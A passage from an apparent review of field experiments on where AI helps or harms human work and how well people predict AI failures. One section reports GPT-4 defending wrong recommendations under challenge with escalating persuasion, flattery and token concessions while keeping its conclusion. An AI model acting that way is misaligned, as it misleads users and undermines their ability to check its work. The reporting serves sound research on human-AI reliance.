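The researchers also had graders score the brand memos from 1 to 10 for how coherent and persuasive they were. The graders, a mix of BCG consultants and business students, did not know which brand was correct. Memos written with GPT-4 alone scored 18% higher than those written without AI, and memos written with GPT-4 and the overview scored 25% higher.

AI made wrong memos more coherent, as well as right ones. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those without AI averaged 5.3 for coherence, and the estimated gain from AI was between 1.4 and 1.8 points. A wrong memo written with AI would therefore score about 7 out of 10, while correct memos written without it averaged just under 6. The comparison is rough, because the estimates adjust for differences between the consultants and only 20 people without AI chose the wrong brand. Even so, a manager who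 judged these memos by their coherence would often have preferred a wrong one written with AI to a correct one written without it.

This makes memos slow to check. A busy reviewer can normally use the quality of the argument as a shortcut, since a person who has misunderstood a case tends to write a muddled memo. That shortcut became much less useful with GPT-4. The reliable way to check a memo was to go back to the spreadsheet and the interviews, which is most of the work of solving the case. Candelon and colleagues make a similar point about users, who may not notice that the tool is wrong for the task because its output is so persuasive.

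### Three ways of working with the model

Steven Randazzo, who studies AI and knowledge work at Harvard and Warwick, and colleagues used the chat logs to sort more than 200 of the consultants into three groups by how they had used GPT-4 on the brand case. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes the groups.

The largest group, 60% of the consultants, worked with the model throughout. Randazzo and colleagues call them cyborgs. They broke the case into steps, gave the model more data, questioned its answers and asked for new versions. Another 14%, the centaurs, kept control of the analysis and used the model for narrower jobs. One asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate over several years, then did the calculation in Excel. The remaining 27% were self-automators, who pasted everything into one or two prompts. Of these,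 44% submitted the output unchanged, and the others made only superficial edits.

The self-automators came close to delegating the case, sending the model's work to the client with hardly any checking. About 12% of all the consultants in the analysis handed in the model's work unchanged. Nobody had told the self-automators that GPT-4 could be trusted with the case, and a poor result could cost them part of their bonus. They relied on the model with far less evidence of its reliability than a careful employer would want before delegating.

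Centaurs gave the most accurate recommendations. The consultants chose their own way of working, so the centaurs may have been more careful people or better analysts, and the result doesn't show that everyone should work like a centaur. Their method does have an obvious advantage on a case like this one, because somebody who reads the interviews and does the calculations personally may notice the detail that the model misses, while a self-automator may never see it.

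Self-automation could also have been a sensible way to do the shoe tasks, where simple prompts produced good work. It was efficient there but harmful in the other arm, so consultants needed some idea of which kind of task they were facing to choose wisely between the habits.

### What happened when consultants challenged the model

The cyborgs followed much of the usual advice, including checking the model's answers, but it didn't always help. The researchers report in Fortune (2026) that some cyborgs asked GPT-4 to check its own work and then accepted a confident justification of a wrong answer.

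Randazzo and colleagues looked at this more closely in a second study, of 72 consultants who had tried to validate GPT-4's output on the brand case. According to Ferrazzi and Smith's *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*, these consultants checked facts, pointed out flaws and pushed back against the conclusion. Randazzo's team went through the logs, which held 4,339 prompts, and classified the model's replies by the kind of persuasion they contained.

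Walsh recounts in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* that when consultants questioned GPT-4's recommendation, it usually kept to it and argued for it harder. At first, it produced more statistics and analysis to support its original answer. When consultants pressed further, the replies became apologetic and flattering and promised greater effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. After more challenges, GPT-4 used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. It might concede a small error but play it down, or tell the consultant "You are correct in your assessment" and continue to support the same brand.

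The volume of material was part of the problem. Consultants got large amounts of data and analysis they had not asked for, which gave them more to check. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes this volume as enough to overwhelm people and lead them to override their own expert judgement.

These exchanges show why questioning a model is a poor substitute for verifying its work. If GPT-4 has overlooked a remark in an interview, asking whether it is sure adds no new evidence. The answer comes from the same model, with the same mistaken analysis already in the conversation. A confident defence would be informative only if GPT-4 defended its right answers more firmly than its wrong ones.

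Randazzo and colleagues recommend checking facts outside the chat and using separate "judge agents", AI systems used only to criticise another system's output. The first suggestion avoids the problem but takes the reviewer's time. The second depends on how good the judges are, and the models tested in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* were unreliable judges.

The 72 people in this study chose for themselves to challenge GPT-4, so the study cannot show whether challenging the model left them better or worse off than accepting its first answer. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education technology, objects that the study used a model from 2023 and doubts that the case has a single correct answer. A student might reasonably defend an unorthodox choice of brand, and a model that did the same would not necessarily be misleading anyone.

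The first objection is fair, and how current models respond to a challenge has to be tested on current models. The second is weaker. A business case is never as clear-cut as arithmetic, but 84.5% of the consultants who worked without AI independently reached the intended answer, which would be unlikely if the evidence in the case did not favour it.

Ordinary users might check less than these consultants did. The participants had volunteered for the experiment, and their bonuses depended partly on making an honest effort.

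### How far the result bears on delegation

The brand case is a single task that the researchers designed to defeat the model. It shows that such tasks exist in a consultant's ordinary work, but not how common they are. If one task in five were like this, a firm would have to change how it used GPT-4. If it were one in 500, the firm might reasonably accept the occasional bad memo in return for faster and better work on everything else. In Gans's terms, the experiment leaves R unknown, because R depends on the mix of tasks a user actually meets.

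The article's central idea is that tasks on either side of the frontier look equally difficult to the people doing them. The experiment's two arms support this less directly than it may seem. The researchers intended the two sets of tasks to be comparably complex, but they did not ask the consultants to predict which tasks GPT-4 would get wrong, and no consultant saw both sets. Perhaps many would have guessed that a case with clues hidden in interviews was riskier than brainstorming about shoes. The preregistration, the plan the researchers filed before the experiment, also did not include the idea of a jagged frontier.

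The arms also differ in how the researchers measured success. The shoe tasks had no right answer, so graders scored the quality of the responses, while the main measure for the brand case was whether the recommendation was correct. When graders scored the brand memos on quality in much the same way, AI improved those scores too. Part of the contrast between the arms may therefore come from this difference in measurement. A shoe launch plan can rest on a bad commercial judgement that graders would not notice unless the shoe had gone on sale.

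The researchers didn't vary how predictable GPT-4's mistakes were, which is the experiment's main limitation as a test of whether unpredictability matters more than the error rate. It would have helped a great deal to give another group of consultants the same model with a warning that it tends to overlook interview details that change the meaning of a spreadsheet. The model would have been no more accurate, but its failure would have been easier to foresee. If the warned group had got about 84.5% of cases right, that would have been strong evidence that the harm came from not knowing where GPT-4 fails. If it had stayed near 65%, a better explanation would be that consultants were saving effort or being swayed by a persuasive draft. Experiments that hold accuracy fixed while changing what users know come closer to this test.

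The experiment also does not show whether fear of unpredictable errors keeps people from using AI. Of the consultants who had access to GPT-4, 97.6% used it at least once during the main task, but *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* notes that the setting strongly encouraged them to. A consultant who would normally keep a confidential client memo away from a chatbot had no such reason to avoid it here. The harm observed in the experiment came from relying on the model too much, not from refusing to use it.

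Finally, most of the consultants were using AI as an assistant. They could question GPT-4, rewrite its text or discard it, and an agent working alone would have lacked whatever they contributed. How much a model helps a person can also be a poor guide to how well it works alone. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) scores models in both roles. The two rankings were only modestly correlated, and the model that did the work best alone lost to others as an assistant on five of seven tasks. A firm therefore could not infer from the 30% gain on the shoe tasks how good a launch plan GPT-4 would have produced by itself.

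## Other field experiments on where AI helps and where it harms

Software developers in a 2025 trial predicted that AI would save them time, but it did not. The earlier study of Boston Consulting Group consultants did not ask participants where they expected GPT-4 to go wrong.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, then estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on the task. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each, and earned $150 an hour.

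When a coin flip determined that AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. The table compares the measured effect of AI with people's estimates of it.

| | Change in working time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
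| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

For a task that would take two hours without AI, the developers expected to need about 91 minutes with it. They actually needed about 143, and afterwards believed they had needed 96. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but even a 2% slowdown contradicts every forecast.

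The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged the effect of AI. Their forecasts of task times had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it.

The developers could also close the AI tool whenever it was wasting their time, as Gans's informed user would. Their slowdown therefore suggests either that they couldn't tell when AI was slowing them down or that they had some other reason to use it. Some said working with AI took less effort, and several said the experiment had led them to overuse it. But Becker and colleagues found no clear difference in slowdown between developers who reported using AI as they normally would and those who reported using it more. They examined 21 possible causes and list over-optimism among the five likely ones.

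### What the developers failed to foresee

The harm to the developers was lost time. On tasks with AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, on top of the time spent writing prompts and waiting. One developer lost at least an hour trying to get AI to solve a problem, then threw the code away and did the work by hand. Undetected errors were probably not the main problem, because three quarters of the developers said they read every line the AI wrote, the group accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and their projects have strict reviewers.

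This again reflects the time spent verifying AI output, which seems hard to learn about from experience. Developers can check whether the code is right by reading it, but they can't tell how long the task would have taken without AI, because nobody does the same task twice. That may be why the estimates fell only from 24% to 20% after months of use.

Developers also seem to have slowed down more on the kinds of task they knew well. AI could help a lot with unfamiliar tasks. One developer estimated that it saved three hours on a first attempt at Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. Becker and colleagues warn that they had too little data to be confident about such subgroups.

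The trial is incomplete evidence for the jagged frontier, though, because its headline results show that developers misjudged AI's average effect, but not how well they could pick out the tasks on which it would help most. A tool that slowed every task by exactly 19% could produce the same results if its users thought it sped every task up by 24%. That tool would have no jagged frontier, and one accurate figure would correct its users' mistake.

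Becker and colleagues also mention early evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone on some of the same projects, often got the core of a task right but typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. A maintainer could learn to expect these problems and still decline to delegate, as the rival view predicts.

### The 2026 follow-up

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which ran the trial, began a second one in August 2025, when many developers were already using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reports data from 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

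METR regards these figures as unreliable and probably too low, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably added to the problem. Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers would start unrelated work while an agent ran.

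The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to the effect of coding tools even by early 2026, when METR thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more than it had a year before. Even so, the developers' forecasts in early 2025 were wrong about the tools they had then.

The tasks that developers withheld may be more informative than the estimates. One developer avoided submitting any issue that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. These are experts with high standards, and fear of unpredictable errors clearly wasn't keeping them from using agents. They also believed they could tell in advance which tasks AI would do well. Perhaps by then they could, but the first group had been confident too, and METR warns that developers' reports of their own speed-ups can be quite unreliable.

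### When the same AI helps one user and harms another

The effect of AI is more orderly in customer support, a narrower job than programming. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support workers who gained access to an AI assistant at different times. The timing was not randomized, so the results depend on the early and late groups being comparable. With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved in both speed and quality. The most experienced and skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

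Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the largest gains from AI on moderately rare problems, where a worker has little experience but the system still has enough data to learn from. Gains are smaller on the most common problems because workers already have plenty of experience with them, even though the system has the most examples of them. By the same logic, AI should also help less with problems so rare that the system has little data on them.

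A manager who knows how often a type of problem comes up, and how long a worker has been in the job, could make a decent guess at this variation in how much the assistant helps. The study measured speed and quality, not whether workers could have made the same guess. The best workers could have ignored any suggestion worse than their own answer, so the dip in their quality suggests that some couldn't make that guess or didn't mind.

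People running a small business have much less information to guide them when they use AI. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya and randomly gave half of them a business adviser built on GPT-4. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, those given the adviser reached it through WhatsApp between May and November 2023, and 80% of the study's participants had never used a generative AI tool before.

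The researchers could not detect any average effect on revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses were doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while those doing well may have gained more than 15%. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, attributes the difference to which advice owners chose to follow. The two groups did not appear to ask different questions or get different advice.

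Of these trials, this one probably comes closest to showing that unpredictability does harm in ordinary life. The weaker owners received advice of mixed quality and chose badly from it. They presumably thought the suggestions they picked were good, since nobody follows business advice expecting to lose money. The 10% and 15% figures are less certain than the overall result because they come from splitting the sample. The researchers also inferred the owners' mistakes from what happened, without asking for predictions beforehand.

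User skill alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the weakest users gained most in customer support and lost in Kenya. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026) gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve online, with or without AI. Everyone did better with AI, but the less educated gained by far the most, as the weakest users had in customer support. But that was a single set task, whereas an entrepreneur has to decide which of many open-ended suggestions to act on, and may wait months to find out whether a choice was right. A weak user can simply take the AI's answer on a task it does well, but the user's own judgement matters a great deal when the answers are of mixed quality and nobody else is filtering them.

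### Tutors that students barely used

Three randomized trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 point in different directions, and at first sight they look like another jagged frontier.

The positive result comes from Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), which covers 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in a randomly chosen half of the classrooms built half of their lessons around Gemini. Students worked in pairs, and the teacher led a discussion afterwards. Test scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations relative to the other classrooms, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.027 to 0.488. Students who were already strong gained more. Google was testing its own product, although it hired an outside firm to write and run the tests.

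*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found a much smaller effect in Tennessee. Over two years in 18 middle schools, students who were behind in mathematics practised on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during their existing remedial sessions. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about the gain expected from Khan Academy's exercises without the tutor, based on other research. Nearly every student tried Khanmigo, but the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake.

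In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 University of Maryland instructors, who taught 2,379 students in total, to offer a GPT-4o tutor in their courses or not. Access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations in comparisons between sections of the same course. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations, but the statistical evidence for this estimate was weaker. Recorded participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 standard deviations.

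The tutor itself is unlikely to have lowered grades by 0.29 standard deviations. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and that only two instructors ended the term with it set to guide students instead of just answering their questions. If the tutor harmed only the students who used it, it would have had to lower their grades by about 1.9 standard deviations (0.29 / 0.15), enough to move a median student into the bottom 3%. Perhaps instructors or students changed their behaviour once the tutor was available. With only 30 instructors, chance differences in teaching and marking could also account for some of the gap.

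A larger university trial found the opposite. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) encouraged instructors to build whatever AI tools they thought would suit their classes, such as practice tutors, coaches that ask questions and simulated clients to interview. Across 7,200 students, scores on exams taken without AI improved by 0.32 standard deviations. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the fit between each tool and its course. That is plausible, and the Sierra Leone result fits it, because the teachers there planned their own lessons. But the trial compared classes that had these tools with classes that did not have them yet, and no group used a generic chatbot, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the tailoring.

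We can learn little about unpredictable errors from these trials because they measured what students learned, and even an accurate tutor teaches nothing to a student who never opens it. Oreopoulos and Low liken the low use in Tennessee to the familiar reluctance of struggling students to ask for help, though distrust might also explain it. If they are right, neither the tutor's error rate nor the unpredictability of its errors kept students from using it. Khan Academy responded by making the tutor start automatically, which suggests that it wasn't mainly worried about trust.

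### Combining human and AI judgement

Most of these trials compared people who had AI with people who didn't, and didn't test the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

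People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. They did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The kind of task made a difference:

- When the task was to choose between set options, the combination lost to the better of the two by 0.27.
- When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, it came out ahead by 0.19, though with too few results to rule out zero.
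- When the AI alone was better than the person, the combination lost to the AI by 0.54.
- When the person alone was better, the combination beat both by 0.46.

Two tasks from a single experiment may explain the last two results. In both, the AI was right 73% of the time. People sorting photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with it, so they would have done better to accept the AI's answer every time.

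Both tasks left room for improvement. If the person's and the AI's mistakes were independent, at least one of them would be right about 95% of the time on the birds and 88% on the reviews, so someone who always knew which to believe would beat the better of the two by around 14 or 15 percentage points. People actually gained 9 points on the birds and lost 4 on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it. That would also fit the Kenyan result.

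In these experiments, people typically saw the AI's answer before making the final decision and still misjudged it, which is a slightly different failure from not predicting which tasks an AI will get wrong. Showing them the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. Most of the experiments predate modern chat assistants, and about 85% of the results concern choices between set options, so the averages may not carry over to an agent that writes software or runs a project.

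If the pattern does carry over, review becomes less attractive as models improve, because the AI alone will beat the person checking it on more tasks. An alternative is to divide the work beforehand and give the person and the AI the parts each does better. Only three of the experiments did this, and their combined gain of 0.22 over the better of the person or the AI alone could easily be chance.

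*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a randomized trial of a customer-service agent at Alibaba in August 2024. In the trial, 302 workers supervised the agent on chats classed as eligible for AI and handled all the others themselves, while 345 workers handled every chat without the agent. The trial covered 680,676 chats over 17 days. The day after it ended, Alibaba began giving the agent to all its workers.

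Unlike the consultants, developers and entrepreneurs, these workers don't have to guess which tasks the AI can handle, because the chats are sorted for them. They still have to notice when the agent goes wrong on an eligible chat, and the pay scheme may not have encouraged them to look hard. Alibaba paid for eligible chats by number, whether the agent or the worker had done the talking, but adjusted pay for ineligible chats with a quality bonus.

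## Experiments on whether people can predict AI failures

Alibaba sorted its customers' chats before any worker saw them, but most people have to sort tasks themselves. They usually do this by seeing an AI get a few things right or wrong and guessing how it will do on everything else. Several groups of researchers have tested these guesses by asking people to predict AI answers they had not seen.

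### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how the model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. The researchers call the rule behind these revisions the human generalization function. It takes the first question and the model's answer to the different one, and outputs the person's belief that the model will answer the first correctly.

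The survey produced 18,972 examples using questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks. Some tasks covered academic or professional subjects such as law, and others were puzzles meant to be hard for language models.

For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers steered the survey towards pairs that were likely to change minds. They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict when a person would revise. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that did not, BERT distinguished them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a baseline that used only whether the earlier answer was right. People therefore generalise in fairly regular ways. They also seem to learn more from errors, since BERT's average predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

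People's predictions about a model can follow a consistent pattern and still be wrong. Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model from Meta, correctly worked out an economic quantity but failed at basic arithmetic. It also correctly tracked which footballer was playing where in one puzzle but failed on another with almost the same wording. In both cases, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would correctly answer the question it got wrong.

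### How a better model can do worse

These mistakes matter because people choose what to give a model. An ordinary benchmark uses the same questions for every model, so a model that does better on every question must get a higher score. Once users choose the questions, the share of right answers becomes

Σ h(x | f) · t(x)

where t(x) is 1 if model f answers question x correctly and 0 if not, and h(x | f) is how often people give it that question. A better model has more right answers, but it may also change h by making people too ambitious.

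Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models that never make a mistake in arithmetic. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user soon learns to give the first model only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. After seeing the second do multivariable calculus, the same user assumes it can do all mathematics and gives it single-variable problems too. If the three kinds of question are equally common, the second model gets a third of its work wrong, even though it matches or beats the first on every question.

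The paper proves that a reversal like this is possible for any two models, provided neither is always right or always wrong. People could give the weaker model only questions it gets right and the stronger one only questions it gets wrong. The theorem does not establish how often such reversals happen.

The stronger model in the calculus example also answers twice as many questions correctly. With the payoffs from the earlier two-agent example, where a right answer gains 1 and an uncaught error loses L, the limited model is worth 1/3 per question and the stronger one (2 − L)/3. The limited model is better only if L is above 1. Misplaced confidence therefore makes the stronger model the worse choice when errors do a lot of harm, which is also when unpredictability did the most damage in the economic models.

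To see whether real models behave this way, Vafa and colleagues compared eight of them with the beliefs that BERT predicted people would have. Each model's score is higher if people would be confident about its right answers and doubtful about its wrong ones, with 1 as the maximum. Higher stakes put more weight on the wrong answers. A user who needs to be 99% sure before using a model is one for whom L is 99. Four of the eight scored as follows:

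| Confidence the user needs | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best when the stakes were low and worst when they were highest. This is probably because it got more of the sample questions right, which raised people's confidence in it on all questions, including those it would fail.

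The reversal is small, though. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on questions the model got wrong, and the results imply that people would have given both GPT-4 and the much weaker Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. The scoring also adjusts for how many errors each model makes, so GPT-4 gets almost no credit at the high-stakes end for making fewer of them. The result therefore shows that people were slightly worse at doubting GPT-4's errors, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 would have done more harm. It also covers only models from 2023 and earlier, and it relies on BERT's estimates of what people would believe after seeing a single answer from an unnamed model. Someone who has used one model for months may be better at predicting its errors.

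### Judging AI by what people find hard

One source of these wrong guesses is that people expect AI to struggle where they would. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. In their model, people think of an AI as they would a pupil sitting a test, with a single level of ability that makes hard questions less likely to go well than easy ones. They then misjudge which questions are hard for it:

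perceived difficulty = w × difficulty for people + (1 − w) × difficulty for the AI

The weight w runs from 0, for someone who sees the AI's own difficulties accurately, to 1, for someone who judges it entirely by human standards.

Dreyfuss and Raux gave the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT got 82% right, and its errors were essentially unrelated to how hard people found the problems. It failed about a fifth of the easiest ones, which no human test-taker did.

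The researchers then paid 911 people for accurate predictions of whether ChatGPT would answer problems correctly. On average they gave it an 80% chance, which almost exactly matched its overall accuracy. But they put its chances at around 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, when both should have been close to 82%. They wrongly thought they could tell which problems ChatGPT was more likely to get wrong, whereas Gans's blind user knows that the gaps are invisible.

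Projection also affects what people learn from a mistake. If an AI fails at something easy, people who think of it as a pupil conclude that it must be bad at everything harder. Participants saw one of ChatGPT's answers and then re-estimated its chances of solving a different, hard problem. Failure on an easy problem lowered their estimates by about 5 percentage points more than failure on a hard one, according to the paper's regression. Success on a hard problem raised their estimates by about 13 points more than success on an easy one, so impressive successes may mislead people more than embarrassing failures do.

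The same reaction appears outside mathematics. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that had to spot people near railway tracks. Missing someone lowered its rating by about 30 points even when the person was barely visible, and by about 12 more points when a human would have spotted them easily. The extra penalty may be reasonable for a train if participants were worried about what else the system would miss.

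Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They found pairs of real answers that parents had rated equally useless, but one mistake in each pair was more understandable. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is as useless as advice on baby food, but it is at least about car seats. The researchers showed 451 parents the understandable failures and 454 the strange ones. Afterwards, 49% of the first group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of the second group. The second group was also less likely to actually use the chatbot (1.3% against 3.3%), though those percentages represent only about 6 and 15 people.

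Both groups saw only failures, so this is some of the best evidence so far that the kind of error can put people off by itself. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so parents who gave up on it probably missed out on good answers. However, strangeness is not quite the same as unpredictability. A parent may reject a chatbot that confuses car seats with baby food because they can't predict its next mistake, or simply because it seems stupid.

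### Whether any easy tasks are safe

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found that how hard a task seems for humans is usually a helpful guide to whether AI will fail at it. They tested 32 models from OpenAI, Meta and the open BigScience project on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting a schedule. For each item, they estimated how likely people thought an average person was to fail. In nearly every case, models made more errors on the items people expected to be harder.

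This seems to contradict the flat pattern in Dreyfuss and Raux's results. The range of tasks may explain some of the difference, since Zhou and colleagues' items ran from one-digit to 100-digit sums, while Dreyfuss and Raux used only multiple-choice school mathematics. Difficulty can help distinguish trivial tasks from nearly impossible ones without being much use for the tasks in between.

A user who wants to delegate easy work without checking it needs a level of difficulty below which the model almost never fails, not just a general tendency to do better on easier tasks. Zhou and colleagues measure this with difficulty concordance, which is perfect if a model gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it. Such a model might have a low average score, but its user would know exactly which tasks to delegate.

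The models had no range of easy tasks that users could safely give them. No Meta model got 60% of even the simplest items right in any of the five areas, after correcting for lucky guesses on the science questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on items of medium or high difficulty and hardly at all on easy ones. Science came closest to being an exception, since GPT-4 was almost perfect there up to medium difficulty. Newer versions also declined to answer much less often, and in many cases gave plausible wrong answers where older versions had declined, so users could not rely on them to say "I don't know" to hard questions.

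Small changes in wording also made failures harder to predict. Zhou and colleagues note that a model that seems to have mastered long sums can fail at "Add 3913 and 92" and then succeed with "3913 + 92 =". Later models performed more consistently when the researchers rephrased a question in 15 natural ways, but some variation remained at every level of difficulty.

Checking the answers didn't make up for this. In a second study, participants marked model outputs as correct, incorrect or a non-answer, or said they were unsure. They typically accepted between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers as right, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers*. They recognised that some questions were difficult but weren't more likely to reject the answers to them. Their judgements were reasonably safe to rely on only for easy sums and a wider range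 of anagrams, because anyone can check those quickly. Most participants were not experts, and a chemist would presumably catch more errors in chemistry, but people often use AI for subjects they don't know.

### Knowing one's own ability

To delegate well, people also need to know how good they are at the task themselves. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, tested this by having participants assign each of 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects to one of ten categories. The researchers paid participants for every right answer and told those who could delegate how accurate the AI was on average.

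| | Photographs classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% |
| Best possible division of the work | 89.9% |

People who could delegate did no better, within the margin of error, than people who could not, and they would have earned more by delegating everything. The AI gained 10 points by giving a photograph to a person whenever its own confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone.

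The comparison is fair in an important respect, because neither the AI nor the people knew which photographs the other would get wrong. Each had only the other's average accuracy and its own confidence to go on. The AI's confidence was a good enough guide to get most of the available gain from delegating, but the people's was not. Participants delegated fewer than one in five of the photographs that people generally found hard, and they were no more likely to delegate the very hardest.

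In a second experiment, participants rated their certainty from 1 to 4 for each photograph. Their ratings were informative, since they were right 87% of the time when they said they were certain and 43% when they were least certain. Explaining a rule to delegate every photograph rated below 4 raised accuracy by only 1.9 points, which could be chance. Enforcing the rule raised it by 2.7. Neither group did detectably better than the AI alone. Participants who were told the rule had followed it and delegated much more, so Fügener and colleagues attribute the small gains to poor self-knowledge rather than distrust of AI.

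People kept work they should have handed over because they misjudged their own abilities, and knowing exactly where the AI would fail would have corrected only part of that. This suggests an obstacle to delegation separate from the AI's error rate and its unpredictability. However, the experiment used photographs and an old image classifier. An accountant probably has a better idea of which accounts are difficult than a member of the public has of which dog breeds are hard to identify.

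People also misjudge how much they would rely on AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use AI on 33% of tasks on average, whereas people who faced the choice used it on 47%. Surveys that ask people what they would delegate may therefore overstate their reluctance.

### Whether experience or training helps

Users can learn to predict an AI's failures only if feedback changes their expectations. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people three kinds of work with what appeared to be one AI. The researchers had scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. Participants did ten items of each kind. For each item, they chose whether to answer it themselves or delegate it, then saw the AI's answer and the correct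 one.

They revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as fast as they would have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief. Suppose someone gives an AI a 60% chance of success and holds that belief as firmly as if it came from ten earlier results. Under Bayes' rule, one failure should lower the estimate to 54.5%. A person who learns at half speed would still be at about 57%.

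Participants also carried their beliefs into unrelated work. If they finished one task 10 points more confident in the AI, they started the next 3 to 4 points more confident. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a mistake, which it was in their experiment because they had set the AI's accuracy on each of the three tasks separately. With real models it could be partly sensible, since a model that is better at one thing is often better at others. But people seem to overdo it. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

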